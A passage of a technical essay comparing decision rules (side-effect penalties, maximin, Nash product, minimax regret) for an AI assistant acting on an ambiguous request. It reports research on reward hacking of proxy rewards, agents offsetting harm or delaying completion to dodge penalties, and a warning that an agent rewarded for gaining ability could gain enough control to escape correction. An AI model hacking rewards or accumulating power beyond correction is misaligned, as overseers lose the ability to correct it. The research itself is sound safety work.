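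To apply the last of these to the folder, we subtract $\alpha$ times the credence-weighted loss from each action's score under R1. With 1% credence in R4, the totals are $10-0.5\alpha$ for Delete, $7-0.05\alpha$ for Archive and $4-0.01\alpha$ for Label. Archive overtakes Delete at an $\alpha$ of about 6.7, Label overtakes Archive at 75, and doing nothing scores highest only above 400. Using the worst loss instead of the average ignores R4's low credence and lowers these thresholds to about 0.07, 0.75 and 4.

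Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent can get around such terms in two ways. It may cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it, or it may put off finishing, since the extra reward or penalty comes only at the end. They prove that the agent will finish if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted and some policy is certain to finish.

### A penalty derived from late instructions

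AUP's penalty is plausible, but its designers did not derive it from a theory of what the agent should do. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closer to such a theory. In its model, an agent has credences over possible reward functions and learns nothing more until a person reveals the true one. At each step, the person does this with probability $p$, whatever the agent has done.

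Before the revelation, the agent can do no better than act on the average reward $\bar R$. Afterwards it pursues the true reward $R$ and can get $V_R^*(s)$, the best achievable total from the situation $s$ it has reached. Until it knows the goal, the agent should therefore act as if each situation were worth

$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s)\bigr],$$

and discount the future by an additional factor of $1-p$ per step, because its provisional policy matters only while the goal remains hidden.

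Two changes that don't affect which policy is best turn this into a penalty. The first is to divide by $1-p$. The second is to subtract what the agent could have achieved at the same step $i$ if it had followed some default policy, which is a constant. The result is

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_i)\bigr],$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the situation that the default would have reached, and the expectation also averages over chance in getting there. The weight is the odds of learning the goal at the next step. If the manager has a 20% chance of clarifying the request in any given hour, it is 0.25, and at 50% it is 1.

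The paper also mistakenly remarks that the weight goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero, and concludes that an agent expecting late correction should be more cautious. In fact, $p/(1-p)$ goes to zero, which is consistent with another result in the paper: if the correction never comes, the agent should maximise the average reward.

This is the expectation rule applied to an agent that will get better instructions. The agent keeps its options open because they are valuable while it doesn't yet know the goal, so the rule doesn't need to consider a worst case. Unlike AUP, it rewards gains in ability. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might then gain so much control that people could no longer correct it. Their model can't represent this danger, because in the model the agent learns the goal whatever it does. They also say they have not derived AUP itself.

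They tested AUP by this standard on the crate and person maps, revealing the true goal at step 10. They drew 1,000 random goals and compared AUP with an agent that simply maximised the written reward. AUP did better for 780 of the goals on the crate map but only 493 on the person map. When the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect, AUP led by 472 and 495 points. Most of that lead arises because the side effect is permanent, and losing 2 points per step for ever adds up to 500 at the paper's discount rate. When the true goal was the exact opposite, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points. These results suggest that AUP protects best against side effects that nobody can undo. They don't show whether penalising gains matters, because an agent without the absolute value behaved identically on both maps.

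### A worst case in the form of a penalty

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from maximin. They assume a reference policy, a known and reasonably safe way of behaving, such as imitating human drivers. When the agent follows this policy, the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$. The uncertainty set contains every reward function with that correlation to the proxy, and the agent maximises its score under the worst of them.

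They solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route to the same formula. Scale the proxy $P$ and every candidate $R$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Each candidate then has the form

$$R = r\,P + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Z,$$

where $Z$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. An imaginary opponent can choose any such $Z$.

Let $L(s,a)$ be how many times more often the new policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ than the reference policy does. The new policy's average reward is the reference policy's average of $L \times R$, which equals

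$$r\,c + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L Z],$$

where $c$ is the new policy's average proxy reward. The variance of $L$ is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, a measure of how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. Of this variance, $c^2$ comes from doing more of what the proxy rewards. The opponent can't exploit that part because $Z$ is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst $Z$ points directly against the rest, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which leaves

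$$r\,c - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - c^2}.$$

So the worst case over a very large set of readings is the proxy reward minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. If $c=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, the worst case is about 0.46 at $r=0.9$ and −0.37 at $r=0.5$. The penalty has no limit for an action that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation doesn't constrain that action's reward.

This also gives a guarantee. If the true reward is in the set and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount, in standard deviations of the true reward. Copying the reference policy scores exactly zero. The formula is positive only if $c$ is positive and

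$$\frac{c^2}{\chi^2} > 1-r^2.$$

The left side is the share of the departure that follows the proxy. At $r=0.9$ it must exceed 19%, and at $r=0.3$ it must exceed 91%. So with a weak proxy, a perfect maximin planner will usually copy the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. They used five simulated tasks:

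- Traffic: self-driving cars merge into highway traffic. The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out their political cost.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxy counts the patient's expected costs, and the true reward counts the risk to health.
- Tomato: the agent waters tomatoes on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
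- Language model: a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.

The reference policy scores zero throughout the table below. The worst cases exclude anything the agent did that the reference policy never did.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
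| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min had the better worst case every time. In the pandemic task it also avoided reward hacking, while ORPO scored below the reference policy. But max-min earned less true reward in three of the five tasks. That comparison slightly favours ORPO, because its setting is chosen using the true reward, which nobody has in practice. In the tomato task, a version of ORPO with a better-trained estimate of $L$ had a worst case of −1.1, better than max-min's, although it went outside the reference policy's behaviour about three times as often.

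All five policies trained with max-min have worst cases below zero. By max-min's own standard, each is worse than a copy of the reference policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them is an improvement. They all did improve on the true reward, but this is an experimental result, not a consequence of the theorem. Perfect optimisation of the worst case could not have given a value below zero, but it might have produced a policy that only imitates the reference policy.

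A narrower set of readings helps. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. Within this set, the worst cases were positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, and the true rewards rose to 16.5 and 3.7. When they evaluated the same policies with the true reward's features, some of which the agent had not seen in training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

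The results also depend heavily on $r$, which the designer has to guess. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of the four tasks that did not involve a language model. In 23 of these 36 settings, the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy it was supposed to improve on. In the traffic task, only $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ gave an improvement. They chose $r$ by looking for the best worst case, but a larger $r$ usually makes the worst case milder only because it shrinks the set. They also suggest having someone score a sample of the reference policy's actions by the true reward, which seems a sounder way to estimate $r$.

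### When a penalty protects and when it only stops the work

A penalty barely reduces an agent's success at its task when the agent can reach its goal without the penalised behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained on system administration and customer service with penalties for breaking specific rules, such as reading a record before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Violations fell almost to zero and the agents still completed their tasks. On a harder benchmark, which a 4-billion-parameter model rarely solved with or without the penalty, harmful actions fell to about a sixth. But somebody has to think of each rule, so these penalties don't help with a concern that everyone has overlooked.

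The trade-off is steeper when the penalised behaviour is part of being useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents receive requests for favours, some of which would harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from these requests from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of all favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked for help fell by the same amount. Automatic checks that reported the errors an earlier action had caused seemed to work differently, since agents kept granting favours but chose safer ways to do so. Unlike a general penalty, which only discourages action, such a report gives an agent information about what to do differently.

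The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, matters as much as its form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent works, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This avoids having to guess a fixed value, but it requires a way to tell which outcomes were undesirable. The method is better suited to frequent, visible mistakes than to a single disaster.

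A penalty on side effects helps the assistant most against large errors that are hard to reverse, such as emptying a folder that has no backup. It makes Archive or Label more attractive than Delete even if the assistant never thinks of the auditor. It helps much less with choosing between Archive and Label, because both keep every file, though the manager may care a great deal about which one the assistant picks. It can also miss a harm that looks small. Deleting one file hardly changes what the assistant could achieve under most random goals, but that file may be the only copy of a contract.

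Keeping side effects small also requires that the outcome of doing nothing be acceptable. Suppose a script will purge the old drafts tonight, and the manager was actually asking the assistant to save them for the auditor. AUP doesn't penalize the assistant for letting the purge run. If the assistant stops the script, it preserves many abilities that the purge would have destroyed, and AUP counts each of them as a side effect.

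## Can the rules be computed when readings multiply?

The expectation, maximin and Nash product rules need a plan's score under every reading, whereas a side-effect penalty can work without a list of what the manager might have meant. The number of readings grows quickly with the number of unclear terms. Suppose the manager's request is a paragraph with ten unclear terms, such as "old", "draft" and "current version", and each has three plausible senses. A reading picks one sense for every term, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ readings. A program that takes a microsecond per score can score a plan under all of them in about 0.06 seconds, but a language model that takes one second per score would need more than 16 hours. With twenty terms there are about 3.5 billion readings, and the language model would need about 110 years to score a single plan.

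The forum commenter who proposed maximising a sum of logarithms predicted that this growth would make the method infeasible. Someone replied that ordinary planning already involves exponentially many plans, and capable agents manage it.

### How planners avoid scoring every plan

Planners can handle a huge number of possible plans because they rarely score every one. A driver who passes 30 junctions, with two roads from each junction to the next, has about a billion possible routes. But the driver only has to compare two roads 30 times, because the faster road is the right choice however the driver reached the junction. So the reply is right that a huge number of combinations need not stop an agent, but this shortcut works only if each route has a single total, such as its travel time.

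Suppose one reading counts minutes, another counts tolls, and the driver wants the larger total to be as small as possible. Whether to take the toll road at the 20th junction then depends on the time and money already spent. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that finding the best worst-case route is NP-hard with only two possible sets of costs, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) proves that, for group decisions without randomisation, maximin is NP-hard even for two people and the Nash product is NP-hard even if everyone values each outcome at 0 or 1.

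Conflict between readings makes these cases hard, and two readings are enough. Much of the difficulty disappears if the actor can choose between plans at random, because this turns a search over separate plans into a smooth problem.

Overlooking a reading is also worse than overlooking a plan. A maximin planner that misses the worst reading overestimates the plan it picks, while a planner that misses the best plan picks a slightly worse one but still scores it correctly.

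### When scores add up across terms

Some lists of readings have a structure that saves nearly all the work. Suppose plan $a$ gains $s_{jk}(a)$ points from term $j$ if the manager meant sense $k$, and its gain under a reading is the sum over the ten terms. The assistant then needs only 30 numbers per plan. If $p_{jk}$ is the credence in sense $k$ of term $j$, the average and the minimum over all 59,049 readings are

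$$\sum_j \sum_k p_{jk}\, s_{jk}(a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \min_k s_{jk}(a).$$

The formula for the average holds even if the senses are correlated, but the formula for the minimum requires every combination of senses to be on the list. If some combinations are incoherent, the sum of the minima can be lower than the plan's score under any coherent reading.

The Nash product doesn't split up this way, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. For example, if two terms each have two equally likely senses, and the first term gives 1 or 5 points and the second gives 2 or 4, the four readings score 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, the sum of the two terms' averages ($3+3$), and their minimum is 3, the sum of the two terms' minimums ($1+2$). Their weighted product is about 5.54, but the weighted products for the separate terms are about 2.24 and 2.83, which add up to about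 5.06.

There is a way around this if the senses are independent. Li and Deshpande (2010), in *Maximizing Expected Utility for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, study choices such as routes whose lengths are uncertain, where the traveller's satisfaction is not proportional to the total length. They use the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and approximate other functions by combining exponentials. The entropic rule, which charges an imaginary opponent for moving credence, is already built from exponentials, so its effective score splits into one part for each term. For the Nash product, a standard identity for the logarithm gives

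$$\sum_r p_r \log g_r(a) = \int_0^\infty \Bigl(e^{-t} - \prod_j \sum_k p_{jk}\, e^{-t\, s_{jk}(a)}\Bigr)\frac{dt}{t},$$

where $r$ runs over all the readings and every gain is positive. Each value of $t$ needs 30 exponentials, so a computer that uses 100 values of $t$ does 3,000 small calculations for each plan.

Terms often interact, though. If the manager asks for old drafts to be deleted, the meaning of "old" matters only for files that count as drafts. If every pair of terms can interact, each plan needs 405 numbers, one for each of the nine combinations of senses in each of the 45 pairs. The average is still a simple sum, but the minimum can be very hard to find. Suppose a plan scores a point for each linked pair of terms that have the same sense. Its lowest score is zero only if the senses can be assigned so that no linked pair matches. Deciding whether they can is the same problem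 as colouring a network with three colours, which is NP-hard.

Another way to shorten the list is to assume that most terms have their usual sense. If at most two of the ten terms have one of their two unusual senses, there are $1 + 20 + 180 = 201$ readings. The robust optimisation survey describes a similar limit for uncertain costs, in which any of $n$ costs can rise but only a certain number can rise at once. The worst-case problem can then be solved with at most $n+1$ ordinary optimisations, which makes the driver's problem manageable again.

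### Averaging the rewards first

The expectation rule also simplifies planning over many steps. A plan's average score across readings equals its score under the average reward function, so the agent can combine all the readings into one reward and then plan as usual. If each reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the agent only has to average the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this as a drawback, because a robot that plans this way ignores the uncertainty they designed their method to preserve.

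Averaging also removes information that the other rules need. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options, A, B and C. Half of the people score them 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half score them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three options average 0.5, so a system trained on the pooled preferences can't identify B as a compromise. A system that keeps the two groups' rewards separate would choose B under either maximin or the Nash product. The same applies to readings, so an assistant that may need to find a compromise should keep each reading's scores separate until it has applied its rule.

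### Maximin as a game

A maximin planner can treat the choice as a game against an opponent who picks the reading. In a world with 100 situations and four actions in each, a policy can be described with 400 numbers, which give how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. A table with a column for every policy would need about $10^{60}$ columns, even without randomisation. A policy's score under a reading is a weighted sum of its frequencies, which must satisfy simple linear equations. The planner maximises a guaranteed score $t$, subject to the policy scoring at least $t$ under every reading. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

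The program has one condition per reading, but few of them usually matter. With $m$ plans to mix, some set of at most $m$ readings fixes the guaranteed score, however long the list is. The planner can look for them as it goes:

1. Find the best policy for a short list of readings.
2. Search all the readings for the one under which this policy scores lowest.
3. If that score is below the guarantee, add the reading to the short list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

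In the folder example, starting from R1 alone gives Delete, which scores only 1 under R2. Adding R2 makes Archive the best plan, with a score of at least 5 under R1 and R2 but only 3 under R3. Adding R3 makes Label the best plan, with a score of at least 4 under every reading. The search in step 2 is also easy if scores add up across terms and senses combine freely, because the planner can take the worst sense of each term separately.

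Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid the linear program. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. There are infinitely many such rewards, but a policy's worst case always puts all the weight on one feature. We can apply their method to a list of readings by treating each reading's reward as a feature. The method starts by giving every reading equal weight. In each round, it finds the best policy for the weighted average reward, then reduces each reading's weight, with larger reductions for readings under which that policy did better. At the end, it picks one round's policy at random.

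To try this on the folder, we multiply each reading's weight by 0.8 for every point the chosen plan gains under it. Archive wins the first two rounds. In the third round, the weights on R1, R2 and R3 are 0.11, 0.26 and 0.63, and Label beats Archive, 4 points to 3.94. Label scores the same under every reading, so the weights stop changing and Label wins every later round. After 20 rounds, the method chooses Archive with 10% probability and Label with 90%, which guarantees 3.9 points. After 200 rounds, it guarantees 3.99.

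The number of rounds that Syed and Schapire need to guarantee a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of $k$. For an error of at most 15% of the full range of scores, their bound requires about 1,040 rounds with ten readings and 4,940 with 59,049. Each round still requires scoring a policy under every reading, but if scores add up across terms, each reading's weight is a product of one factor per term, so 30 factors are enough to represent all 59,049 weights.

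Syed and Schapire also give a version for tasks that an expert has demonstrated. It scores each policy relative to the expert's, so the best policy does at least as well as the expert's under every reward in the set. This version would suit an assistant that had watched a colleague tidy other folders.

### The Nash product and regret

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, describe how to optimise the Nash product over the same frequencies that the linear program uses. Its logarithm is concave in these frequencies, meaning that its graph has no separate peaks, so a method that keeps improving a policy can't get stuck at a merely local best. One such method uses ordinary planning at each step. If the current mixture $a$ gains $g_i(a)$ under reading $i$, the planner gives that reading a weight of $p_i/g_i(a)$ and finds the best policy $b$ for the weighted sum of rewards.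 It then computes

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{g_i(b)}{g_i(a)}.$$

If this is at most 1, no mixture has a higher product than $a$. Otherwise the planner moves towards $b$ and repeats the calculation. The logarithm of the product can still rise by at most the amount above 1, so the planner can stop early once that amount is small enough.

The search starts at Delete, where the sum for Archive is 2.07. Of all mixtures of the two, Archive alone gives the highest product, so the search moves there. At Archive, the sums are 0.98 for Delete and 0.72 for Label, so the search ends.

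This works because the rule averages a plan's possible results under each reading before multiplying. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite order, where the agent multiplies first and maximises the average product. In their example, a coin toss gives one of two users 1 and the other 0. Each user's average reward is 0.5, but one user always gets nothing, so the product is always zero. A policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5 is better by this standard. They prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is NP-hard, whereas the version that averages first can be solved efficiently. They accept the harder problem in order to be fair to people in every run. An assistant with one manager has less reason to do so, since only one reading is correct.

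Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin when the readings form a continuous range. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, consider rewards that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which a user's answers might supply. They credit Xu and Mannor with the proof that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard. Computing even one policy's largest regret requires a search over both the rewards and the best policy for each. The largest regret can lie at any corner of the set of rewards, and even a modest number of inequalities can produce an enormous number of corners. With an explicit list of readings, the planner can find the best score under each reading separately and then solve one linear program.

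Regan and Boutilier reduce the computation by first finding every policy that is best for at least one possible reward, because only these policies matter for regret. They found that the number of uncertain quantities in the reward affects the amount of computation far more than the size of the world does. The next table gives averages over 20 random problems with 64 situations.

| Uncertain quantities in the reward | Policies that are best for some reward | Time to find them |
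|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

With two kinds of uncertain reward, by contrast, increasing the number of situations from 4 to 64 only raised the number of policies from about 3 to 11. The times are for 2010 hardware, but the growth would be a problem on any computer. Regan and Boutilier found that a small subset of the policies gives a very close approximation. The effort may be worthwhile. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports experiments in which minimax regret led to much less regret under the true reward than maximin did.

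### Sampling readings

When an agent can't go through all the readings, it can sample some at random according to its credences. This works well for averages if no reading has extreme stakes. In the folder table, Delete averages 0.5 points more than Archive, and with 100 sampled readings the expectation rule would rank the two in the wrong order about 6% of the time.

Rare readings are a bigger problem. A sample of 100 readings misses one with 1% credence with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Reducing this to 5% takes a sample of 299. If the sample misses R4, the "leave this folder alone" reading, a maximin planner will act instead of doing nothing, and so will a Nash planner that measures gains relative to doing nothing. Missing a rare reading can also change which plan has the highest expected score. Share, the plan that scores 10,000 under a reading with 1% credence, averages 101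 over all the readings but only 1 in a sample that misses that reading. Sampling therefore prevents some fanatical choices, but only when it happens to miss the readings that drive them.

For maximin, there is a bound on how many samples are enough. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use it to keep simulated systems, including a model of a Boeing 747, within safe limits despite unpredictable disturbances. Applied to readings, the planner draws $N$ of them independently and picks the mixture of plans with the highest lowest score on the sample. Let $n$ be how many numbers the planner can adjust. If

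$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n\Bigr),$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$, the readings under which the chosen mixture scores less than it did on the sample have a total credence of at most $\varepsilon$.

A mixture of Delete, Archive and Label has two free probabilities, and the guaranteed score is a third number, so $n = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the bound is 3,364 samples. The exact formula behind it gives only about 1,900. Neither figure depends on the number of readings, so the same sample size would be enough for ten terms or a thousand, provided the assistant is still choosing between three plans. But the bound limits only how often the plan falls short, so the remaining 1% could include a reading under which the plan is disastrous.

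A planner needs far fewer samples if it can score each term separately. Suppose all 59,049 readings are equally likely and one combination of senses is the worst for a plan. A sample of 100 readings has only a 0.17% chance of including that combination, but the chance of missing any particular sense of a term is $(2/3)^{100}$, which is practically zero. The planner can therefore find the worst score for each term within the sample and add these up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot similarly took the worst candidate for each square separately, so it needed fewer samples but was more cautious.

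All these calculations assume that the samples follow the credences, which is doubtful if a language model produces the samples. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions left most of them strongly biased towards a single interpretation of an ambiguous sentence. Models preserved the uncertainty better before this training. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested models that turn plain questions into database queries. Even when a model could answer every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

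Drawing more samples and sorting through them helps only partly. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared four methods of selecting a few varied queries from a large pool of samples. At their chosen settings, the methods recovered only 51–53% of the correct interpretations in the pool, and none could recover one that was missing from it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes an alternative in which a model writes its interpretations one after another, and seeing the earlier ones encourages it to look for different ones. For the ten-term request, it might be better still to ask the model for the possible senses of each term separately and then combine them. The model may easily name a sense when asked about a single word, even if it rarely uses that sense in a complete reading.

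### Readings that make no difference

Some readings on a long list are different reward functions that rank every policy the same way. For example, adding five points to a reward when the assistant opens the folder and subtracting the same value when it closes the folder changes when points arrive, but not which policy is best. Engineers call this potential-based shaping and often use it to speed up training.

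Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual uncertainty sets contain families of equivalent rewards. These are harmless in principle, but when a program searches for the worst reward in small, noisy steps, many steps only move it from one equivalent reward to another. Their method replaces each family with a single representative, and they prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case score unchanged, provided the shaping adds nothing to the total reward.

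That condition matters because maximin depends on where each reading's zero is. Their introductory example has two actions that lead to the same place and earn rewards of $r_1$ and $r_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ affects which action is better. Both actions originally have a worst case of 0. If we represent each family by setting $r_2$ to zero, without adjusting any later reward to compensate, the first action's worst case becomes −1 and the second's stays at 0. If we instead make the two rewards average zero, maximin prefers a coin toss. Expectation and Nash planners can merge such readings without this problem, as long as they add up the credences and shift the default's score too.

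In a small grid world, Liu and colleagues' method reached a much better worst-case score than ordinary maximin training and wasted almost none of its search steps. On eight harder tasks, including simulated robots and video games, it raised the score under the original reward by between 9% and 108%. On a simulated walking robot, they also gradually put back the redundant part of the reward that their method had removed. The robot's score fell steadily from −188 to −260 as they did so, which is good evidence that the redundancy was slowing training.

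### Splitting a large decision

An agent can also save work by dividing a decision into parts and deciding each one separately. Under the expectation rule, this works whenever scores add up across the parts. Under maximin, it works if each part has its own uncertain terms, which can take any combination of senses. But when one reading governs several parts, deciding them separately can give poor results under both maximin and the Nash product.

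In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of Jenny, who is split equally between two moral theories, the Nash product rule has her toss a fair coin for each of two choices taken alone. When she takes them together, it leads to a compromise, which is to fund work on extinction risk and let the two people die. Writing the choices as differences in score shows why:

| Choice | First theory | Second theory |
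|---|---|---|
| Funding work on extinction risk instead of helping the homeless | +19 | −1 |
| Letting two people die instead of killing one | −1 | +19 |

Suppose Jenny considers only the first choice and funds work on extinction risk with probability $q$. The gains over each theory's worse option are $19q$ and $1-q$. Their product, $19q(1-q)$, is highest at $q = 0.5$. The 19 does not affect the answer because the rule does not depend on each theory's units. This is useful when nobody knows how to compare the theories, but it leaves out how much higher the stakes are for each theory in one choice than in the other.

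Maximin has the same problem if Jenny can randomise and each theory's zero is halfway between its two options. For each choice taken alone, a fair coin scores zero under both theories, while either option without the coin scores below zero under one of them, so maximin picks the coin. When Jenny considers both choices together, maximin picks the compromise. The expectation rule picks the compromise whether she considers the choices separately or together, since $19 - 1$ is positive for both changes.

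Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, a term from decision theory. In principle, a person should consider all their choices at once, but nobody can. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a usable rule should give much the same answer across a wide range of ways to divide up a decision, and they count the Nash rule's failure to do so as a serious problem.

A planner can avoid the coin tosses if it knows roughly how much it will gain in total under each reading. The mixture with the highest Nash product also maximises a weighted sum in which each reading's weight is its credence divided by its total gain, and a weighted sum can be maximised one choice at a time. Jenny's compromise gains 19 under both theories, measured from each theory's worst combination, so the weights are equal and making each choice separately gives the right result. But the weights depend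 on all the choices together, so the planner has to estimate them and correct them as it goes.

Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018), in *Markets for Public Decision-making*, use prices to coordinate decisions. Each person gets the same amount of artificial money and spends it on influence over the yes-or-no issues they care about most. The market reaches the best possible Nash product if there is a separate price for every pair of people who disagree on an issue. With only one price per issue, the result can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of people. Deciding every issue by a fair coin flip would guarantee each person only half of their maximum.

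When an assistant considers more requests together, the original difficulty returns because their readings multiply. Fifty requests with three readings each have about $7\times10^{23}$ combined readings. Adding scores across requests also requires a common unit, so the assistant has to make comparisons that the Nash rule avoids within a single request.

Applying the rule to all the tasks together can give a different choice from applying it to each one separately. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to tidy fifty folders, and the folder table applies to each. If the manager means the same thing every time, the assistant's gains are fifty times larger and the Nash product still favours Archive over Delete. But if the intended reading varies independently from folder to folder, good and bad guesses mostly cancel out. Choosing Delete every time then has a Nash product of about 324, compared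 with 300 for Archive. An assistant that applies the rule to each folder alone would still choose Archive all fifty times.

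## What changes when the meaning can be learned later?

An assistant with fifty folders to tidy can learn what the manager wants instead of guessing every time. The manager may answer a question, complain about the first folder or leave a clue. In the earlier model of an agent that expects late instructions, the agent learns the goal whatever it does. An agent that has to look for evidence must also decide how much that evidence is worth, and the rules differ widely on this.

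### A signal that raises the guarantee

The designer of the low-impact maximin machine worked out an example with two readings and three outcomes. Outcome A scores 5 under the first reading and 0 under the second, B scores 0 and 5, and C scores 3 under both. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that points to the right reading 75% of the time, whichever reading that is.

Without the signal, maximin picks C, which guarantees 3. (A coin toss between A and B guarantees only 2.5.) With the signal, the agent can choose A when it points to the first reading and B when it points to the second. If the first reading is right, this policy has an expected score of

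$$0.75\times5 + 0.25\times0 = 3.75,$$

and the same is true if the second is right. The guarantee rises from 3 to 3.75, so maximin follows the signal. With an accuracy of $q$ the policy guarantees $5q$, which beats the compromise when $q$ is above 60%.

The agent doesn't need a credence in either reading. The 75% is the chance of a correct signal *given* a reading, so the agent can calculate the policy's score under each reading and take the lower one. Frequentist statisticians, who avoid prior probabilities, judge their methods in much the same way.

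An agent using the expectation rule might ignore this signal. If it starts 90% sure of the first reading, always choosing A averages 4.5, while following the signal averages 3.75. A signal for the second reading lowers its credence in the first only to 75%, so A still has the highest average.

Maximin does require knowing how accurate the signal is under each reading. If the signal is right 90% of the time under the first reading but only 55% under the second, following it guarantees 2.75. An agent that can randomise can guarantee 3.5 by choosing B whenever the signal points to the second reading, and otherwise choosing A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9.

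### Evidence the agent already has

The designer also found that the low-impact machine can guarantee no expected loss under any reading only if it starts with all the relevant information its users have. It calculates every score conditional on that information, so it can't learn anything more about the readings from evidence the information already includes.

Suppose the starting information describes the manager so fully that the agent can predict their answer to any question. If the agent is sure that the manager will name the first reading, whichever reading is right, following the answer means choosing A, whose lowest score is 0. If it expects the manager to name the first reading with probability $r$ under both readings, following the answer scores $5r$ and $5(1-r)$, the lower of which is at most 2.5. In both cases, maximin selects C again.

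The manager's answer might be excellent evidence in the ordinary sense. An expectation agent that could predict the answer would already have raised its credence in the reading it supports, but a maximin agent has no credences to raise. So the agent must be well informed for the safety promise to hold, but must still have something to find out if it is to learn. The designer saw no clear way to meet both conditions without weakening the promise.

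### What an answer is worth

In the folder table, a reliable answer from the manager would let the assistant choose Delete under R1, Archive under R2 and Label under R3, for gains of 10, 5 and 4. Asking may reduce the gain by the same amount under every reading, for example by taking up the manager's time. The last column below gives the largest reduction the assistant should accept in order to ask.

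| Rule | Without asking | With a reliable answer | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 6.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Nash product | 5.81 | 7.41 | about 1.5 |
| Minimax regret | regret of 3 | regret of 0 | 3 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Maximin gains nothing because no plan scores above 4 under R3, and Label already scores 4 everywhere. If asking takes any time at all, a maximin assistant won't ask. In general, a reliable answer raises maximin's guarantee by

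$$\min_i \max_a g_i(a) - \max_a \min_i g_i(a).$$

This can also be large. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, it is $5-3=2$, while an expectation agent that is 90% sure of the first reading would give up only 0.5.

Maximin does worst when the list includes R4, "leave this folder alone." The assistant then does nothing, which guarantees a score of zero. No action scores above zero under R4, so an answer can't raise the guarantee, and the assistant has no reason to find out whether R4 is true. The Nash product rule, measured from doing nothing, rules out asking if the question takes even a few seconds of the manager's time under R4. Under the expectation rule, the value of an answer rises from 1.4 to about 1.9, because the answer now also protects against Delete's loss of 50.

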